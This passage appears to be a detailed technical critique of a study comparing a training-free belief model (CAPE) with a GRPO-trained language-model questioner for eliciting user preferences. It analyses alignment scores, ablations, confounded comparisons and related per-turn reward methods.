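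Gemini wrote the questions with the whole profile as input, while Gemma is given only the part that remains. That part doesn't show that a particular user has a view on animated musicals, so Gemma has to learn which question usually comes next for similar profiles. The training resembles fitting a belief model in this respect, because it draws on which topics earlier users with similar answers had preferences about.

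To test the questioner, Montazeralghaem and colleagues let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then compared the resulting profile with the true one. Fine-tuning the questioner raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49 when the simulated user was a model they had trained for the task. Both metrics measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning also helped when the user was played by a Gemini model without that training. Including the earlier questions in the profile, not just the answers, helped the trained questioner avoid repeating itself.

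Without a terminal reward, nothing in the training measures whether an answer is useful. The order of the questions comes from Gemini's judgment of what is general, and recovering a minor detail can raise the score even if it would not change any recommendation. Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not test whether the recovered profiles led to better recommendations. A language model wrote the profiles by summarizing real people's film ratings. Many have the same headings, such as genre, director and humour, so a question policy could score fairly well by learning these headings and going through them in order, whatever the user answered.

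## The direct comparison of the two approaches

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a question policy trained by GRPO, using the same simulated users for both. They took 100 problems from each of four benchmarks: MedQA (medicine), AIME (mathematics), SocialIQA (social situations) and CSQA (commonsense questions, such as why someone might walk to work instead of driving). Each problem had 50 simulated users, with profiles from *PrefDisco*. Each method could ask five questions and then had to produce a preference profile. GPT-4.1 used these profiles to write the responses for both methods, so any difference in alignment should come from the profiles.

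CAPE used its regression model with the selection rule that had performed best on each benchmark's validation data. The main comparison was with the GRPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B, at the checkpoint with the best validation score. The other baselines were the same Llama with the same instructions but without the GRPO training, CollabLLM, and the population average. The language models received a description of every criterion and of each level on its scale, while CAPE's regression received only numbers, so in this respect the language models had more information.

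The first version of the paper, *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, called the method Pep, for Preference Elicitation with Priors. The average alignment scores are the same in both versions, but the efficiency claim has changed. The first abstract claimed 3 to 5 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning, and Bose and colleagues still give that range on the ICML page, under the new name. The revised abstract gives 2.5 to over 15 times. The figures for the four benchmarks are 2.5, 7, and over 15 for the other two, so none is between 3 and 5.

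### Alignment scores

The table shows each method's result as a percentage of the oracle's, averaged over 20 trials. It also gives the unweighted average across the four benchmarks and the range of the standard deviations.

| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CSQA | Average | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, told to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 1.9–2.3 |
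| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Population average | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 1.2–1.8 |
| GRPO | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 | 2.4–3.1 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 1.1–1.8 |

CAPE has the highest score on every benchmark and beats GRPO by 12 points on average. The population average, which involves no questions, also beats GRPO, by 7 points on average. It leads by 10.8 points on SocialIQA and 17.2 on CSQA, which is too much to attribute to scoring noise. Its 1.8-point lead on MedQA is smaller than GRPO's standard deviation, and GRPO leads by a similarly small margin on AIME. The standard deviations may understate the uncertainty in GRPO's results because they measure variation between late checkpoints. Bose and colleagues don't mention training the policy more than once, and a second run of reinforcement learning can turn out quite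 differently.

Reinforcement learning raised the same Llama's score from 25.3% to 68.5%, a far bigger improvement than the 5 points by which CAPE exceeds the population average. So the model did learn from training, but it still did worse, on average, than a table of mean preferences.

### How much of CAPE's score comes from asking

CAPE scores 80.8% with five questions. With no answers, its regression should predict something close to the population average, which scores 75.5%. If so, the questions and everything CAPE infers from the answers account for only about 5 points of its score.

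A more informative scale puts the population average at 0% and the oracle at 100%:

| | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 16% | 23% | 29% | 21% |
| GRPO | −7% | 7% | −60% | −62% |

After five questions, CAPE covers roughly a fifth of the distance on this scale. The gain is real, since it appears on all four benchmarks and exceeds the spread between trials on each, but CAPE still misses nearly four fifths of what distinguishes one user from the average user.

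The gain is also small in absolute terms. CAPE's average raw score on MedQA was 4.44 out of 5. The oracle cannot score above 5, so the 22.6% of the distance between the generic and oracle responses that CAPE did not close is at most 0.56 points, and the whole distance is at most about 2.5. CAPE's advantage of 4.2 percentage points over the population average is therefore at most about 0.1 points on the judge's scale. It is doubtful that a real user would answer five questions for that improvement.

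An average profile probably does so well for users who supposedly differ so much because a generic response omits most of the listed criteria. For example, one simulated user for MedQA, a luthier in Kraków called Piotr Nowakowski, wants symptoms grouped into recognizable patterns, which a generic response may not do. If most of the users who care about grouping want a lot of it, an average profile will include that preference, and Piotr will get what he wants even though the assistant knows nothing about him. Much of the gap between the generic and oracle responses would then come from knowing what people might want from an explanation of this problem, and only the rest from knowing what this user wants.

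For a developer who already has complete profiles from earlier users, the population average is the baseline to beat, because it needs no conversation and hardly any computation. CAPE beats it by a modest margin, but GRPO does not in this experiment.

### Counting the questions each method needs

To compare efficiency, Bose and colleagues took CAPE's alignment after a given number of questions and counted how many questions GRPO needed to match it. GRPO needed about 2.5 times as many on AIME and 7 times as many on MedQA. On SocialIQA and CSQA, GRPO's score after 15 questions was still below CAPE's score after one.

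Much of CAPE's apparent advantage per question in these ratios comes from the methods' different starting points. On SocialIQA, the population average scores 82.1% with no questions, while GRPO scores 71.3% after five. CAPE is probably ahead before it asks anything, in which case the number of questions GRPO needs is a poor measure of how informative CAPE's one question was. By the same measure, the population average would be infinitely more efficient than GRPO on three of the benchmarks, since it matches GRPO's five-question score without asking any.

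GRPO's result after 15 questions is more puzzling. Its response still scored lower than CAPE's did after one question. A problem has about 15 criteria, so a questioner that asked about each one once, in any order, would know the user's complete profile, and its response should score close to the oracle's. Choosing poorly among unasked criteria therefore cannot explain GRPO's result. Either the policy kept asking about the same criteria, or it lost much of what users told it when it wrote the profile. The instructions may have contributed, because they limit how many preferences the model may list. The model was also trained on five-question conversations, so 15 questions may have been too unfamiliar.

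### What happens without correlations or without a selection rule

Bose and colleagues also removed parts of CAPE and measured how much of the gap between the population average and the true profile each version closed. With five questions, the full method closed 24% of the gap, and a version with randomly chosen questions closed 21%. A version without correlations between preferences stayed near the population average however many questions it asked.

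They conclude that most of the method's gain comes from the correlations. The result fits that, but the version without correlations did worse than it should have. Asking five random questions reveals, on average, one of the three criteria that a user cares about. If each of the three accounts for an equal part of the gap, the direct answers should close about a third of it without any inference, which is more than the complete method achieved.

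Something must be limiting the effect of the direct answers. The profile may contain too much. The oracle's response has to satisfy two to four wishes, while CAPE gives GPT-4.1 predictions for all 15 criteria, and a response that tries to follow all of them may not adequately address the few that matter. If so, a better belief model would help less than a way of telling which criteria a user is indifferent to. Alternatively, the version without correlations may have failed to pass the user's direct answers on to GPT-4.1, in which case the experiment removed more than the correlations and exaggerates their importance. The description of the experiment doesn't settle which of these happened. A useful control would take the population average and overwrite it with the user's five answers.

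The evidence on question choice looks contradictory at first. According to the same analysis, adaptive selection saves one question, because five adaptive questions do as well as six random ones. But the raw judge scores after five questions hardly differ between the selection rules:

| Selection rule | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.43 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.32 |
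| Information gain | 4.44 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 4.33 |
| Information gain, randomized | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.31 |
| Uncertainty | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| Uncertainty, randomized | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.32 |

On every benchmark, random choice scores within 0.01 of the best rule, and the standard deviations range from 0.01 to 0.04. Information gain and random choice both average 4.36 over the four benchmarks. On AIME, random choice beats both rules that always take the top-scoring question.

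The saving of one question and the difference of 0.01 on the judge's scale describe the same small effect. Adaptive selection closed 3% more of the gap than random selection did, and the gap averages 24.5 percentage points in the share of oracle, so the difference is about 0.7 percentage points. If the generic and oracle responses are 1.5 points apart on the judge's scale, that comes to 0.01. Such a small difference can save a whole question because, by the fifth question, each further answer improves the response very little.

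Users would notice being asked one fewer question, so the saving could still be worthwhile if it is real. But Bose and colleagues themselves attribute CAPE's performance mainly to the belief model's inferences rather than the selection rule, and the raw scores support this attribution.

The paper also includes an example that makes the questions look more effective than the scores do. Two users with opposite tastes ask why someone might walk to work, and CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences. Random questions would find one of the three on average. If CAPE regularly found all three, its responses should score close to the oracle's, and random questions should do much worse than they do. The example therefore can't be typical, though it shows what the method can do in a good case.

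### Two differences tested as one

CAPE and the GRPO policy differ in which criteria they ask about and in how they turn the answers into a profile, and the experiment changes both at once. The next table shows the combinations, with the questions in the rows and the method of producing the profile in the columns. The figure for random questions is an estimate based on the 0.7-point difference above.

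| Questions | Statistical model fills in the profile | Language model writes the profile |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE's | 80.8% | not reported |
| GRPO's | not reported | 68.5% |
| Random | about 80% | not reported |
| None | 75.5% (population average) | not reported |

The most useful missing result is the score for GRPO's questions combined with CAPE's belief model, which we can roughly estimate from the other figures. If GRPO's questions were useless, the belief model should still score about as well as the population average, 75.5%. If they were as good as CAPE's, it would score 80.8%. At least 7 of the 12 points between the two methods would therefore come from how they produce the profile, and at most 5 from the questions.

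GRPO's questions may be no worse than random ones, in which case the profiles account for nearly the whole difference. In the only GRPO conversation that Bose and colleagues print in full, the user had no strong preference on four of the five criteria it asked about. Random questions would do about as well, since a user who cares about three of 15 criteria should care about one in five. One conversation is weak evidence, but the estimate of at least 7 points doesn't depend on it.

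The instructions make this difference larger than it had to be. The questioner may list only preferences that the conversation supports, and under its prompt GPT-4.1 must not assume preferences that "were not discussed" and must use neutral defaults for them. CAPE's profile has a value for every criterion, and GPT-4.1 treats each value as something the user said. The population average gets its 75.5% by assuming preferences that were not discussed, which the baselines' instructions forbid. This probably explains much of why the untrained Llama and CollabLLM score so low. Some baselines may have had different instructions, since the appendix also prints a shorter prompt that asks for the user's complete profile.

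The GRPO policy seems to have partly avoided the restriction. A model that learns one or two real preferences from a conversation probably couldn't reach 71.4% on MedQA by listing only those. Since training also changes how the model writes the profile, it may have learned to list popular preferences regardless of what the user said. That would explain why its scores on MedQA and AIME are near the population average, although other explanations are possible.

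A simple test that needs no further training would be to keep GRPO's list as it is and fill in every missing criterion with the population mean. If GRPO's score rose to about 80%, the comparison would mostly reflect the choice of default values.

Bose and colleagues state a narrower hypothesis than the headline result suggests. They ask whether learning the structure of preferences separately from the question policy works better than training everything end to end. CAPE did better than the end-to-end system on these data when the two were compared as complete systems. Bose and colleagues also argue that the comparison is fair because CAPE, GRPO and the population average all learn from complete profiles, and so receive the same amount of supervision in different forms.

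Both methods are trained on the same profiles, but CAPE gets the value on each criterion directly, whereas GRPO gets only five answers and one score per conversation. A developer who owns complete profiles would have no reason to withhold them from the language model, even if one could argue that this difference is a disadvantage of end-to-end training and belongs in a fair test. The developer could first fine-tune the model to predict the rest of a profile from a few answers, and then use reinforcement learning only for the questions. Such a model would be a stronger baseline than the one in the experiment.

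### How correlations carry over to new problems

CAPE has to apply its correlations to new problems, but criteria rarely recur between problems. The overlap is 5–8% on MedQA and AIME and 3% on SocialIQA and CSQA. If each criterion has its own regression, it is not obvious how the model can predict anything useful about a new problem.

Part of the difficulty disappears if the overlap refers to pairs of problems, which is the natural reading. Suppose the model learns from 80 problems and any two problems share 3% of their criteria. A criterion in a new problem then has a 3% chance of appearing in any given earlier problem, but a 91% chance of appearing in at least one of the 80. With an overlap of 8%, it is almost certain to have appeared. The model can therefore usually estimate a mean for each criterion, so the population average can work on new problems.

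Correlations are harder, because the model must have seen two criteria in the same problem.

| Overlap between two problems | Chance that a criterion appeared earlier | Chance that a given pair appeared together |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 7% |
| 5% | 98% | 18% |
| 8% | over 99% | 40% |

These figures assume that criteria are spread across the problems at random. Related criteria probably appear together more often than chance, which would help CAPE. But at an overlap of 3%, the model would have no data on most pairs of criteria in a new problem. It could not learn how preferences on those pairs are related, for example that people who dislike a conversational tone want formal definitions.

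If CAPE's advantage came from correlations between particular criteria, it should be larger on benchmarks with more overlap. The results don't show this pattern. CAPE closes 16% and 23% of the gap to the oracle on the two benchmarks with more overlap, and 29% and 21% on the two with less. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways.

The size of the regressions raises the same question. A regression would need about 800 inputs to use an answer about any criterion in the data, but CAPE's have only 28. So when a criterion appears alongside different criteria, the old weights belong to criteria that are no longer there. The paper doesn't explain what happens then, though the code should show it.

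Some users may want more of everything than others do, so that a high answer on one criterion predicts high answers on the rest. This pattern could carry over without any shared pairs, and a regression could pick it up even if it identified the other criteria only by their position in the list. The correlation would be real but much cruder than the link between tone and definitions, and a model with a single number per user could represent it. Comparing CAPE with such a model would show whether CAPE learns anything more specific.

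### Conditions that may have helped CAPE

The comparison uses a fixed list of criteria and a fixed answer scale. GRPO's policy asks, for example, for the user's preference for "Storytelling Approach" from 1 to 5. CAPE needs answers in this form, but a language model doesn't, and the comparison doesn't measure its ability to ask in ordinary words. Bose and colleagues also trained two policies that ask more naturally, one of them without the list, but they report transcripts of those policies and leave both out of the alignment table. They name free-form questions and answers as the next step for CAPE.

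The filter that removed the most common criteria probably hurt GRPO too. Bose and colleagues say that GRPO does well when the same criteria keep recurring, because it can then learn one sequence of questions that suits most users. This fits the scores, where GRPO is about 5 points behind CAPE on the two benchmarks with more overlap and 19.5 points behind on the other two. Keeping the common criteria would increase the overlap and presumably bring GRPO closer to CAPE. A real assistant would need to know about common preferences such as level of detail, so the filtered data may be a poor guide to how far apart the methods would be in use. However, an assistant can learn common preferences once and store them, and the filtered data concentrates on preferences that depend on the task, for which a cold start remains a problem.

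The simulated users sometimes answer with preferences they don't have. Piotr's profile contains only two preferences, for grouped symptoms and for going through information at his own pace, but when GRPO's policy asked him about "Error Prevention Focus", he gave it the maximum of 5. The simulator's instructions forbid inventing preferences but allow a reasonable answer, based on the persona, to a question about something related. Piotr is a meticulous craftsman, so his answer could be allowed. The judge scores only the preferences in the profile, so an assistant would gain nothing by believing him. Similarly, in the example about walking to work, a user with three preferences gave CAPE a definite value on all five criteria it asked about. Such answers add noise to what CAPE infers and to the conversations GRPO learns from, and it is unclear which method suffers more.

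Bose and colleagues defend using passive simulated users, arguing that this separates how well the method seeks information from how talkative or cooperative people are. They acknowledge that real users may be noisy or inconsistent and may change their minds. Noise could affect the two methods differently, though nobody has tested this. CAPE's regression learned from complete, consistent profiles and treats each answer as correct, so a careless answer also changes its predictions for other criteria. GRPO at least learns from conversations with the simulator, and could in principle learn to give less weight to unreliable answers.

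The comparison tests RL with one algorithm, one base model and one published set of training settings. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dates from 2024. Bose and colleagues argue, in effect, that size isn't the obstacle, since a small regression beats this 8-billion-parameter model. Their result shows that a method with access to complete profiles doesn't need a large model, but not that a larger model trained by RL would do no better. A more capable model might infer that someone who wants academic citations probably doesn't want jokes, and might include that in the profile if its instructions allowed it.

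### Rewards for individual questions

The experiment also covers only terminal rewards. Other researchers have trained questioners with a reward for every turn. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) treats the possible conversations as a tree in which each branch $e$ is one question with its answer. To make credit assignment easier, it gives each branch a reward of its own:

$$R_{\text{turn}}(e) = Q_{\text{la}}(e) + \alpha \min(|\Delta_e|, \delta_{\max})$$

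The first term, the lookahead value $Q_{\text{la}}$, scores what can still follow from that point in the conversation, so a question gets credit for setting up better ones. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, counts the pieces of information that the answer revealed, $|\Delta_e|$, up to a maximum of $\delta_{\max}$, so that one very productive question cannot dominate the training. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead value at that point, minus a penalty for wasting a turn.

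*InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards a turn according to how much the user's reply affects what the model does next. The algorithm computes the probability of the model's next action twice, once with the reply and once with the reply hidden. The reward is the average difference in log-probability over the words of that action. It is close to zero if the model would have asked the same question without the reply. A reply can change the next question without improving it, so *InfoPO* combines this reward with the score for the outcome, and adjusts the balance according to how well the outcome scores distinguish between the conversations in a group.

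Either method might produce a better question policy than the one CAPE competed against. But if at least 7 of the 12 points come from how the methods produce the profile, even perfect credit for every question would leave more than half of the difference, unless the training also taught the model to fill in preferences it hadn't asked about.

No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison or published criticism of it so far. The closest related work is *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, whose method resembles CAPE's mixture model. It represents a user as a mixture of AI personas from a fixed list, uses a language model to predict how each persona would answer, and updates the mixture after every reply. It aims to predict a person's responses to further questions and psychometric measures from a small number of questions. It is therefore a second example of a belief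 model limited to a few questions, but it does not test whether other researchers would reproduce CAPE's advantage over GRPO.
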